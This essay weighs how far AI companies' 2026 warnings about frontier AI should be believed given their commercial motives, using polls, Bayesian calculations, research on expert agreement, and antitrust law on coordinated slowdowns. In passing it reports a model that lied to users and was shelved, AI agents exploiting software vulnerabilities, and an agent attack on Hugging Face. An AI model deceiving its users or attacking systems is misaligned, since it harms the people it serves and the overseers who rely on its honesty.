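Pollsters asked Americans about AI many times in 2026, but few published polls seem to cover whether people believe AI companies' warnings or why they think the companies give them. The closest question came in May, when CBS News (2026) and YouGov asked 2,064 adults why AI companies promote the technology. Most chose increasing corporate power and replacing human workers, and fewer chose scientific or medical advances. CBS News and YouGov did not ask about the companies' warnings, but people who think a company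 promotes AI to gain power may well suspect its warnings too.

Anthropic published its own survey of 51,993 Americans in June. 新智元's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), a Chinese news article about the survey, reports that 71 per cent wanted regulation and only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to manage what they build. The 15 per cent figure is embarrassing for Anthropic as an AI company but helps it argue for regulation, so we can't infer much about its motives from its decision to publish the figure.

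Most other polls asked about speed. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026 in which 55 to 77 per cent of respondents thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Some of that range comes from the wording. When CBS News and YouGov asked in September what American companies should do about the speed of AI research and development, 55 per cent wanted them to slow down or stop. Within ten days, Quinnipiac University found 77 per cent in favour of slowing or stopping, but its question included the phrase "until their safety can be evaluated", which gives people a reason to say yes and implies that the delay will end.

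None of the speed questions that Hendrix lists mentions the companies' motives, but the results suggest that public support for a slowdown didn't depend on the September essays. Fox News found in January that 59 per cent of voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), published in August, found 72 per cent support for pausing or slowing development so that each new model could be evaluated more carefully.

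Many people can fear AI and distrust the companies at the same time. Most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). About eight in ten think it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, as Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Someone who distrusts Anthropic may therefore want stricter rules, whereas Sacks draws almost the opposite conclusion from the same distrust.

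Public concern is also less urgent than these percentages suggest. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 voters commissioned for a group that Alex Bores founded. Republicans and Democrats agreed that the public, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future, a result that suits the group. But the same voters ranked AI last among 13 issues they cared about.

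Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 that, in experiments, reading about existential risks from AI made people more worried about catastrophe without making them less worried about immediate harms. This is evidence against the idea that doomsday warnings distract the public from present problems. It does not show whether people react differently when the warning comes from a company that could profit from it.

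A pollster could test this cheaply by randomly assigning people to three groups. The first would read a warning from an unnamed scientist, the second would read the same warning from the head of an AI company, and the third would read the company head's warning along with an explanation of how the company might gain from a slowdown. Each group would then rate how likely the danger was. A separate question could ask whether the speaker seemed mainly worried about safety, mainly protecting a business, or both.

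### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Tobacco and drug companies have usually gained by making their products look safe or effective, although Philip Morris later supported regulation. A company calling for a slowdown is saying that its own product could do harm, so readers cannot simply reverse the figures from Barnes and Bero or Cochrane and apply them to its warning. The figures apply more directly to an AI company's reassurances, such as a safety report on a model it is about to sell.

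Financial interests can also lead people to find harm that isn't there. In a 2004 study, Joseph Gitlin and colleagues re-examined 492 chest X-rays from asbestos lawsuits. Doctors working for the plaintiffs had reported signs of lung disease in 95.9 per cent of them. Six independent specialists, who did not know where the X-rays came from, reported such signs in 4.5 per cent. The lawyers had presumably chosen X-rays that helped their cases, so doctors working for plaintiffs won't always be so far off.

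Competitors have a similar interest in finding harm. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* (2016) examined 31 reviews of artificial sweeteners and weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 that had no industry funding. Competing industries funded the remaining four, and all four reached unfavourable conclusions. Four reviews are too few to estimate the size of the effect reliably, but they suggest that the bias favours the funder's interests.

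The asbestos doctors and the sweetener industry's competitors pointed to harm from somebody else's product, much as a company selling closed AI models does when it warns about open-weight ones. When Amodei or Altman warns about frontier models in general, his company could gain from a resulting rule but could also lose customers who believe the warning. No comparable body of research measures how having both incentives affects a speaker's claims.

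Selective research and public advocacy also mislead people in different ways. A doctor who sees two successful trials can't tell that the company ran five and left three unpublished. Doctors waited years for Turner and his colleagues to compare the journals with the regulators' files. An essay like Amodei's also leaves out a good deal, but everyone knows it is an argument for something, and opponents can answer it quickly. Sacks replied to the September essay within hours.

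AI companies publish essays, but they also test their own models and choose which results to release. If a company ran twenty tests for dangerous behaviour and published only the two most frightening results, each report could be accurate and the overall impression still wrong. The same would be true if it published only the eighteen reassuring results before a product launch. Medical journals and regulators responded to selective publication by requiring researchers to register many trials before starting them, so that outsiders could see which ones never produced a published result. An AI company could give its embedded evaluators a list of planned tests in advance and let them report how many of them it had left out of its published results.

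## Calculating how much a motive should lower belief

The students who guessed the value of jars of coins knew they should distrust a paid adviser, but not how much. Anyone who hears an AI company's warning has the same problem. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, shows how far evidence should move a belief. People who use it have to estimate probabilities that nobody can measure precisely, but they also have to state their assumptions.

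### The same warning from two speakers

The calculation starts with a prior, which is the probability a person gives a claim before hearing the new evidence. The prior is easiest to use as odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20 per cent prior gives odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule multiplies the two:

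odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The probability is the odds divided by the odds plus one. Odds of 3, for example, convert back to a probability of 3 ÷ 4, or 75 per cent.

Zenker (2012), in *Bayesian Argumentation*, explains that evidence makes a claim more likely if the likelihood ratio is above 1, less likely if it is below 1, and neither if it is 1. Someone whose prior is 0 or 100 per cent cannot learn from any evidence.

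Suppose, using illustrative figures, that a voter thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that frontier AI poses a serious danger, and then hears a warning from someone with nothing to gain. Such a speaker would warn with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.05 if it were not. The warning is therefore 12 times as likely if the danger is real, so the odds rise from 0.25 to 3, and the voter should now think the danger 75 per cent likely.

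If the speaker runs a company that could profit from alarm, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.5. The ratio is only 1.6, which raises the odds to 0.4 and belief to about 29 per cent.

Suppose 20 of 100 technologies are dangerous. The disinterested speaker warns about 12 of the dangerous ones and 4 of the 80 safe ones, so 75% of the warnings are true. The company warns about 16 of the dangerous ones and 40 of the safe ones, so only about 29% of its warnings are true. The company misses fewer dangers, but its false alarms make each warning much less informative.

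A motive therefore moves the likelihood ratio towards 1 but doesn't normally push it below 1, so a self-interested warning is weak evidence of danger rather than evidence of safety. A voter who followed the LessWrong post's advice to ignore the labs' warnings would stay at 20 per cent instead of moving to 29. The error is small with these figures but would be large if the company rarely raised false alarms.

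One way to estimate the probabilities is to ask how likely the speaker is to give a warning regardless of the truth. If that chance were 50 per cent, and the speaker otherwise behaved like the disinterested one, the probabilities would be 0.8 and 0.525, close to those in the example. Even a 10 per cent chance lowers the voter's belief from 75 to 52 per cent. The disinterested speaker's warning is convincing because that speaker so rarely gives false alarms, and the 10 per cent chance makes false alarms almost three times as common.

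Research occasionally supplies one of the numbers. Passive smoking is harmful, yet 29 of the 31 reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties concluded that it wasn't. Even if these authors would always conclude that a harmless exposure was harmless, the likelihood ratio for their conclusion would be at most 31 ÷ 29, or about 1.07. The other authors found no harm in 10 of their 75 reviews, so the ratio for them could be as high as 75 ÷ 10, or 7.5.

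### When a warning could count against the danger

A warning is evidence against danger only if the speaker is more likely to give it when there is no danger than when there is. A profit motive doesn't usually create that difference, because a company that benefits from alarm benefits just as much when the alarm is justified.

Some people's support does count against what they support. Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012), in *Because Hitler did it!*, studied the argument that something must be bad because Hitler favoured it, a special case of the ad hominem. On a Bayesian analysis, the argument's strength depends on how much more likely Hitler was to favour bad things than good ones. In two of their three experiments, they asked participants for the relevant probabilities, used Bayes' rule to calculate how convincing each person should find the argument, and compared that with the person's rating.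 In the third, they gave participants the frequencies instead. The ratings matched the calculations well, even though the researchers adjusted no numbers to improve the fit.

This shows that ordinary people can weigh a fact about a speaker roughly as the theorem requires. But the probabilities they start with may still be wrong, and the two sides in the AI dispute disagree about those probabilities.

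In *Trump supported it?!* (Madsen, 2016), 252 American adults, most of them Democrats, read dialogues in the summer of 2015 about an unnamed policy. One character had "no idea" whether the policy was good or bad, which implied a prior of 50 per cent. Participants' average belief that the policy was good rose to 65 per cent when they learned that Bernie Sanders supported it, and fell to 31 per cent when they learned that Donald Trump did. They thought that an untrustworthy politician without expertise would support 18 per cent of good policies and 71 per cent of bad ones.

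Those answers make sense if an untrustworthy politician wants different things from the voter. Someone who dislikes Amodei might apply the same reasoning to his warnings and conclude that AI must be safe. That would follow only if Amodei were more likely to warn about imaginary dangers than real ones. A company might do this if it hid real dangers to avoid lawsuits and publicised imaginary ones to get attention. If the probability of it giving a warning were 0.3 when the danger was real and 0.5 when it was not, a warning would lower the voter's belief from 20 to 13 per cent. But the company would need to know which dangers were real and expect more trouble from admitting them than from being caught hiding them.

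A warning can also lower belief in the danger if the evidence it offers is weak. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, asked 95 students whether a fictional applicant should be admitted to study mathematics at university. When the applicant's maths teacher wrote only that he was punctual and tried to look smart, the students' ratings fell. The same remark had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met him once a term, and it raised the ratings when it followed strong praise from the teacher. The students seem to have reasoned that a teacher who knew of any mathematical talent would have mentioned it. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) predicts that weak evidence will also count against a claim when listeners expect the speaker to make the strongest possible case.

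The company in the example might publish detailed evidence, give a vague warning or say nothing:

| What the company does | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Voter's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes detailed evidence | 0.6 | 0.05 | 75% |
| Gives a vague warning | 0.2 | 0.45 | 10% |
| Says nothing | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9% |

The company still warns with probability 0.8 or 0.5 overall, but a vague warning now halves the voter's belief, because a company that has a strong motive to frighten people and can see all its own test results would normally publish the frightening ones.

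This reasoning works only if the speaker is free to publish. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complains that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September, gave no evidence for his warning. But a former employee may have a duty of confidentiality, and a company has good reason to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon. In those cases, the listener can infer much less from the missing evidence.

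### Adding a costly action

Suppose the company follows its warning by delaying a profitable training run. The voter estimates that, among companies that had already given such a warning, 30 per cent would delay if the danger were real and 5 per cent would delay if it were not. A delay is therefore six times as likely if the danger is real, so the voter's odds that it is real rise from 0.4 to 2.4, which raises belief from 29 to 71 per cent.

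If investors and recruits reward caution, those figures might be 40 and 20 per cent. The ratio is then 2, and belief rises only to 44 per cent. Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its six-week delay, so an observer might reasonably lean towards the lower result.

The estimates for the delay have to account for the warning, because a company that wants good publicity may both warn and delay for that reason. Treating the two as unrelated would give the company credit twice.

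A delay also shows at most that the company believes its own warning. If a sincere company judges danger no better than the disinterested speaker does, the warning and delay together cannot have a ratio above 12. In this example, no sacrifice by the company could raise the voter's belief above 75 per cent. The voter would need evidence about AI itself to go higher.

### Four executives on one Saturday

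Berkowitz reported that on 12 September the leaders of the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. How much their combined warnings should raise a voter's belief depends on whether they reached their views independently. If they did, and each warning had a ratio of 1.6, the combined ratio would be 1.6⁴, or about 6.6, and the voter's belief would rise to 62 per cent. If three of the executives were echoing Amodei, the ratio would still be 1.6 and belief would stay at 29 per cent.

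The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained why in an article on how a layperson can choose between rival experts. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, begins with a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. The followers would agree whether the guru was right or wrong, so their agreement adds nothing, however many there are. Goldman then shows that the same can be true of people who sometimes disagree. Once Amodei has warned, what matters about Altman is this ratio:

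chance that Altman agrees if the danger is real ÷ chance that Altman agrees if it is not

If Altman would agree with a warning 80 per cent of the time whether it is true or false, the likelihood ratio is 1 and his agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if he would agree 40 per cent of the time in both cases. His agreement adds evidence for the warning only if he is more likely to agree with a true warning than with a false one.

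According to Goldman, this can happen if the second person either has separate evidence, as another eyewitness would, or examines the first person's reasons critically before accepting them.

Several facts suggest that the September statements overlapped. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) described two of the executives as supporting a call Amodei had already made. ABC News noted that the consensus followed Coxon's resignation, so all four men may have been responding to the same public alarm. They had also all heard about the attack on Hugging Face, which should count as evidence only once. Their companies could all have gained from slowing down together, so they would have been likely to agree even if the danger was not real.

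However, the other executives' views were partly independent of Amodei's. OpenAI had paused frontier training in August, weeks before the essay. Hassabis had reservations about the details, which suggests that he had thought about them. Each executive also knew about unreleased models that the others had not seen. If each of the other three would agree with probability 0.9 when the danger was real and 0.75 when it was not, each would multiply the ratio by 1.2. The combined ratio would be about 2.8, and the voter's belief would be 41 per cent.

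The same problem is much worse for open letters. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees, has 1,171 signatories, but their signatures are not independent evidence, because colleagues read the same reports and talk to one another. If they were independent, a ratio of only 1.01 for each signature would give a combined ratio of more than 100,000, enough to convince almost anyone of the danger.

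The letter has one advantage over the executives' statements because its signatories could not have been echoing an essay that appeared two months later. Some also gave their own reasons. Dawn Song cited her team's tests, in which AI agents found and exploited real software vulnerabilities. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement would help establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Song's comment is closer to independent evidence, while Schulman's is more about politics than danger. Stephanie Chan mentioned that Hassabis and other leaders had supported being able to slow down, so a reader who counts both her and Hassabis may be partly counting the same opinion twice.

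Goldman adds that a small group of reliable, independent people can outweigh a larger group that is neither. This also applies to the AI companies' critics. Within about three weeks in September and October, Jones and at least three other writers argued that AI companies use talk of extinction to sell their products. They may be right, but they were making the same argument, so their agreement doesn't amount to four independent pieces of evidence about the companies' motives.

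### A confession or an advertisement

American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for some statements so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. A chief executive's statement that the company's product could kill people seems to qualify, because customers might leave, regulators might step in, and victims could quote it in court.

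The critics think the warning is good for business. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity also seems to deserve a huge share of society's resources. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, writes that such stories attract press coverage and impress investors. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, jokes that an AI able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle work emails. Serazio concedes that a warning can be both sincere and useful as advertising, though Coxon had insisted his was "not a marketing stunt".

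The two interpretations differ mainly in how often the company would warn if there were no danger. If a warning mostly hurts the company, the probability of a warning might be 0.5 if the danger is real and 0.02 if it is not, and the voter's belief would rise to 86 per cent. If a warning works as advertising, those probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.8, and belief would rise only to 22 per cent. Knowing that an executive is sincere doesn't show which interpretation is right, since a sincere executive may also find that warnings are good for business and give them more readily.

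Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs, with suggested uses including organising a book club and writing a eulogy. If warnings about extinction sold subscriptions, at least some companies would presumably use them in their commercials. This is evidence against the theory that the warnings are meant to attract ordinary customers, but investors may react differently, and companies do not pitch to them on television.

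The content of a warning can also affect how much a commercial motive should lower belief in it. Buyers want a powerful model but not a disobedient one. "Our next model may be smarter than any scientist" is a boast as well as a warning, whereas "our model lied to users and we don't know how to stop it" is much harder to use as marketing. OpenAI cited deception when it explained why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so that explanation looks more like a confession than a general forecast of superintelligence does.

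Timing is weaker evidence of a commercial motive than critics suggest. Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay came while Anthropic was preparing for its November listing, but large AI companies are nearly always raising money or releasing something. If a company is within a month of such an event for eight months of the year, two-thirds of its warnings will fall within a month of one by chance. A researcher would need to show that warnings are more common at those times than expected by chance.

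The most direct evidence would be internal company documents, such as those disclosed in a lawsuit. They could show whether a company had tested frightening messages on investors, or whether its sales staff had complained that the chief executive was scaring customers away.

Old statements can show that someone held a belief before they had a financial reason to. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He can't have invented that view to protect OpenAI. But a person who has expected disaster for a decade might have given the same warning in 2026 whatever the latest tests showed, so the warning is weaker evidence about those tests.

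### When the speaker stops mattering

A listener who can check the evidence directly has little reason to care who presented it. Suppose OpenAI published the complete logs of an attack by its agents, and the voter judged that such logs were ten times as likely to exist if the danger were real as if it were not. The voter's belief would rise from 20 to 71 per cent. If Altman then called the logs alarming, the voter should stay at 71 per cent, because his remark would add no information to the logs. The result would be the same if Sacks had published them.

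In what Goldman calls direct justification, the listener has good reason to believe both an argument's premises and the step from them to the conclusion. A layperson rarely has this for a technical argument, because experts rely on many statements that only other experts can assess. But the layperson may notice that one side answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, which is some evidence of who knows more. Goldman warns against relying on quick or polished delivery, which a speaker can learn from coaching.

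A reader can also follow an argument without being able to judge it. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, points out that if false arguments in some field sound as convincing to a reader as true ones, then finding an argument convincing is no evidence that it is true, which means the likelihood ratio is 1. A legislator who has found both Amodei and his critics completely persuasive may need to ask an independent specialist.

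The speaker's motive can also affect which evidence reaches the public, as it did with unpublished drug trials. If OpenAI chose the logs, the voter should ask what else it had. An outside investigator with access to all the logs would remove much of this problem. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* describes recent Bayesian arguments that facts about a source are relevant evidence in a wide range of situations, whereas older textbooks often treated them as a distraction.

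People often make the mistake of attacking the speaker when they could examine the evidence. *Ad hominem attacks on scientists can be as damaging as critiques* (Fradera, 2018) describes an experiment in which about 500 students judged scientific claims by named researchers. Allegations of past misconduct made students doubt a claim even when the misconduct was unrelated to it, and could do as much damage as criticism of the evidence.

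One reason may be convenience, since Goldman observes that an expert's interests are among the easiest things for an outsider to find out. But he suggests that the expert's past record may be the best guide. An outsider who cannot calculate the date of an eclipse can still look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Some AI forecasts will also become easy to check. Amodei's forecast about a swarm taking over the internet covered at most twelve months, so by September 2027 security researchers should have a much better idea of whether he was right about what such agents could do.

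Jones is too harsh when he judges the warnings by track record. He lists failed predictions by technology leaders, including Bill Gates's 2004 forecast that spam would disappear within two years and Musk's promise of a person on Mars. These were optimistic promises about other technologies, and Gates's error is little reason to doubt Amodei's judgement. Jones also treats the fact that loss of control has not happened yet as evidence against the warnings. But nobody would be alive to read a forecast of extinction after it came true, so the fact that it has not come true yet is weak evidence against it.

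### How the answer changes with the inputs

The table below applies the example's figures to three people with different priors.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief from a 5% prior | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested speaker warns | 12 | 39% | 75% | 92% |
| Company warns | 1.6 | 8% | 29% | 62% |
| Company that always warns does so again | 1 | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| Company gives only a vague warning | 0.44 | 2% | 10% | 31% |
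| Company warns and makes a costly delay | 9.6 | 34% | 71% | 91% |
| Four companies warn, partly independently | 2.8 | 13% | 41% | 73% |
| Four companies warn, fully independently | 6.6 | 26% | 62% | 87% |

The prior matters as much as the motive. Two people who trust Anthropic equally could still put the probability at 8 and 62 per cent because they disagreed about AI before Anthropic said anything, and arguing about Amodei's sincerity would not bring them much closer.

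The other important number is the chance of a false alarm. Suppose the prior is 20 per cent, and the company has an 80 per cent chance of warning if the danger is real and a 50 per cent chance if it is not. A warning then raises belief in the danger to 29 per cent. If the company were certain to warn about a real danger, that figure would rise only to 33 per cent, but if its chance of a false alarm were 10 per cent instead of 50, it would rise to 67 per cent. Someone investigating a company's motives should therefore concentrate on what it would have said if its tests had found nothing.

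### Mistakes that the calculation can hide

People can easily count a motive twice. The voter who arrives at 29 per cent has already allowed for the company's interest. If he then halves the result because "they would say that", he ends up below 15 per cent, which is less than he believed before the warning. He has treated weak evidence of danger as evidence of safety. A person can also count the motive twice by choosing a low prior because AI companies promote the idea of danger, and then discounting their warnings for the same reason.

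False precision is another risk, because an answer of 28.6 per cent comes from three guesses. If the prior could be between 10 and 40 per cent and the ratio between 1.2 and 3, the answer could be anywhere from 12 to 67 per cent. An honest official would report that range and then look for evidence to narrow it.

It can also be reasonable to act on a risk that seems unlikely. Jones reports that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance that AI will kill everyone within about ten years at 10 per cent. Hubinger therefore thinks it probably won't happen, so a critic who shows only that it is unlikely hasn't contradicted him.

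Whether to act depends on the cost of acting and the size of the harm. Suppose a disaster would cost $2 trillion and a precaution would reduce its probability by a quarter. The precaution's expected saving would be $500 billion multiplied by the probability of the disaster. If the precaution cost $50 billion, it would be worth buying at any probability above 10 per cent. The voter should support it at 20, 29 or 75 per cent, so the company's motive makes no difference. If it cost $200 billion, the probability would have to be above 40 per cent, and only a disinterested speaker's warning would justify it, not the company's.

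A self-interested speaker can exploit this reasoning by exaggerating the damage. Claiming ten times as much damage lowers the required probability from 40 to 4 per cent, even if the speaker offers no better evidence that the disaster will happen. An official should therefore ask for separate evidence of how severe the harm would be, and discount a company's estimate of the severity as carefully as its estimate of the probability.

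## Judging the remedy when its authors stand to gain

A voter who thinks frontier AI is probably dangerous still has to choose a remedy. A company can be right about the danger and still add a provision that benefits itself to a bill that would make people safer. The tobacco law that Philip Morris supported addressed a real danger and also made it harder for competitors to launch new cigarettes. A legislator who believes a warning may be easier to exploit than a sceptic, because she is in a hurry to pass something.

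But instead of accepting or rejecting a company's proposal as a whole, she can change the part that makes the company money and see what is left.

### The changed-rule test

The first step is to find the provision that produces the private gain and rewrite it to remove the gain. The second is to check whether the revised rule would still make people safer and whether the company still supports it.

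Suppose a bill makes every AI developer pay for a $10 million audit each year. In the earlier example, a large developer came out $2 million ahead because the audits put twenty small developers out of business. Congress could instead pay for the small developers' audits, at a cost of $200 million a year. Every model would still undergo an audit, so the safety benefit would remain. But the small developers would stay in business, and the large one would recoup none of its $10 million.

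If the large developer still supported the bill, it would be paying $10 million a year for the safety it had asked for. If it dropped its support, the legislator would learn that it valued the audits at less than $10 million, which is not much for a company with $20 billion in revenue. She would learn far less if it dropped its support over a rule that cost $5 billion, because a sincere company might also refuse to pay that. The company's lobbying requests are again better evidence than its public praise.

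The company's support is the less important half of the test. If the changed rule is just as safe and does less harm to competition, it is better whether or not the company supports it.

Sometimes a private gain is harmless, and removing it would be a mistake. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Jon Kleinberg and Hoda Heidari modelled a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. The two share the revenue, and a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both. They found that a weak minimum applied only to the specialist could make the final product less safe than having no rule.

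Suppose that without a rule the developer would do four units of safety work and the specialist three, for a total of seven. A law then makes the specialist responsible for bringing the total to six. The developer may now do only one unit, knowing that the specialist has to do the other five. The product meets the legal standard but is less safe than it would have been without the law.

A large lab that asked for rules on the firms adapting its models, but not on itself, could therefore weaken safety while appearing to support it. A legislator applying the test would extend the standard to the lab. Laufer and his colleagues found that a strong enough standard for both the lab and the adapting firm could leave both better off, because each could rely on the other to do its share. Their gain would then come from a safer and better product, and there would be no need to remove it.

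### The request for an antitrust exemption

An antitrust exemption would let competitors make agreements that competition law might otherwise forbid. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in September Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between the labs "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

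Both men could be right, because labs can do a lot for safety without agreeing on how fast to go. They can let in outside evaluators or warn each other about a dangerous flaw. But under Amodei's September plan, the companies would also agree to limit their rate of progress, and in November Altman and Brockman proposed that labs agree on limits on what AI can do. A waiver for conversations would not obviously cover either agreement.

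Some members of Congress were already working on a broader exemption. In June, Latta (2026) proposed one in the House in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. In July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed a very similar amendment to the annual defence bill (Congressional Record, 2026). Both versions would let companies share information about serious AI risks and, if they first notified the attorney general in writing, coordinate delays or limits on training and releasing AI. In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year.

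The Trump administration was hostile. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. He said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted both regulation and an exemption. Godoy (2026) notes in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. The administration later made the same accusation when it called the request "moat-digging", since a moat in business is whatever protects a company from competitors. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

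Ferguson's argument is strongest when it considers the requests for an exemption and for regulation together, since an exemption would let a cartel enforce its agreement and regulation could keep newcomers from undercutting it. But a sincere safety agreement would also need both, so the requests don't show whether the companies are acting as a cartel or out of fear.

President Trump's own objection fits badly with the claim that regulation would protect the leading AI companies from competitors. Huamani reports that he asked why the industry's leaders wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy" if the government enforced it strongly. A rule that bankrupts those companies does not protect them. The two criticisms could be true of different rules, which is another reason to look at the terms of each proposal.

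### What competition law allows

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains how American courts might apply the Act to a joint pause.

A court would first look for an agreement. A company that slows down alone has not made one, so OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's training delay carry little legal risk.

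If there was an agreement, the court would decide which standard to apply. Judges assess most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the justification. An agreement among competitors to restrict output is a standard example, and a joint pause looks a lot like one.

Even under the rule of reason, the companies might not be able to defend the pause by arguing that it made people safer. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics stopped engineers from competing on price, on the grounds that cheap bids would lead to poor work and endanger the public. The court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already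 decided that competition was good for the public, so an industry that considered itself an exception had to persuade Congress rather than a judge.

AI companies could argue that their case differs from that of the engineers, whose ban covered every project, however safe. Labs could agree to pause only when a model failed a test for dangerous abilities. Felstead adds that the harm from AI would be catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no dealings with the companies, which might make a court more sympathetic. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation, including state lawsuits that the federal government does not control.

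The legal risk also depends on how a pause would work. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk but also little assurance that any will. A formal agreement would be more reliable but carry much more legal risk. In an intermediate version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who decides when they must all stop. That would be easier to defend legally than a formal agreement, although one developer's failed test would still hold back another's product. The monitoring and penalties that make a pause effective also help prove that the developers have an agreement.

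Courts and officials have good reason to be wary even when companies say they are cooperating for the public's benefit. In the 1950s American carmakers began a joint programme on pollution controls and agreed to share their patents. The Justice Department sued them in January 1969, alleging that they had used the programme to avoid competing on pollution controls. According to the government, the companies had agreed in 1964 to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. California then approved devices made by outside suppliers, and the carmakers managed to fit their own controls to the 1966 models. They settled the case later in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, and promised not to agree to delay such equipment.

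AI companies could delay safeguards in the same way. If the labs agreed on common safety standards, they might also agree, openly or tacitly, not to exceed them. A lab with a better but more expensive way to monitor its models would then be under no pressure to use it. An exemption should therefore cover agreements to hold back dangerous models, but not agreements to hold back safety measures.

The lobbying immunity that Allied sought unsuccessfully in the conduit case comes from a 1961 Supreme Court decision, *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight*. Truck companies had sued railways that ran a publicity campaign for laws against trucking. The Court ruled for the railways even though they had disguised some of their publicity as the work of independent groups. This immunity should cover Amodei's November outline of a law, but not a private agreement on the pace of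 development.

The law therefore does little to stop companies from asking Congress for self-serving rules. Legislators have to identify those rules themselves.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers nationwide. According to Huamani, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, mostly through the public statements of 12 September, and that slower progress makes a subscription less valuable. They also cite the July letter by AI company employees as evidence that the coordination began earlier.

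The plaintiffs object only to the companies agreeing among themselves to slow down without an antitrust exemption. They do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down, to companies asking the government for regulation, or even to the request for an exemption.

To win, they would have to prove an agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007, in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, that similar behaviour by competitors is not enough even to start such a case, because companies often act alike without agreeing to. Musk's "Dario is right" does not commit SpaceXAI to anything. OpenAI had paused training before Amodei's essay appeared, and released two more models that same month. But within nine hours of the essay, the leaders of three rival companies had endorsed its proposal to coordinate, and a court could reasonably want to see what the four companies said to one another in private.

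News organisations had reported no ruling in the case by early December. Even a weak claim can worry a company, because a successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times the loss. If slower progress made a subscription worth $1 less a month, ten million subscribers would lose $120 million in a year and could recover $360 million. Amodei's concern about antitrust law therefore had some basis, even if it was also an excuse.

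The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. Lawyers who win class actions usually receive a share of the money, so Rowley has a financial interest as well, though that interest does not affect whether an agreement existed.

### Whether the companies need an exemption

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether safety cooperation needed special protection. The Chamber is the largest business lobby in the United States and represents companies in many industries, including some that sell AI and some that buy it. It chose the experts and published their answers without names, so its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) shows the range of opinion better than it shows how many experts hold each view.

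Most of the experts opposed an exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another wanted the government to regulate AI directly, because the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives. At least one thought that explicit coordination required an exemption or guidance to avoid "a slippery slope".

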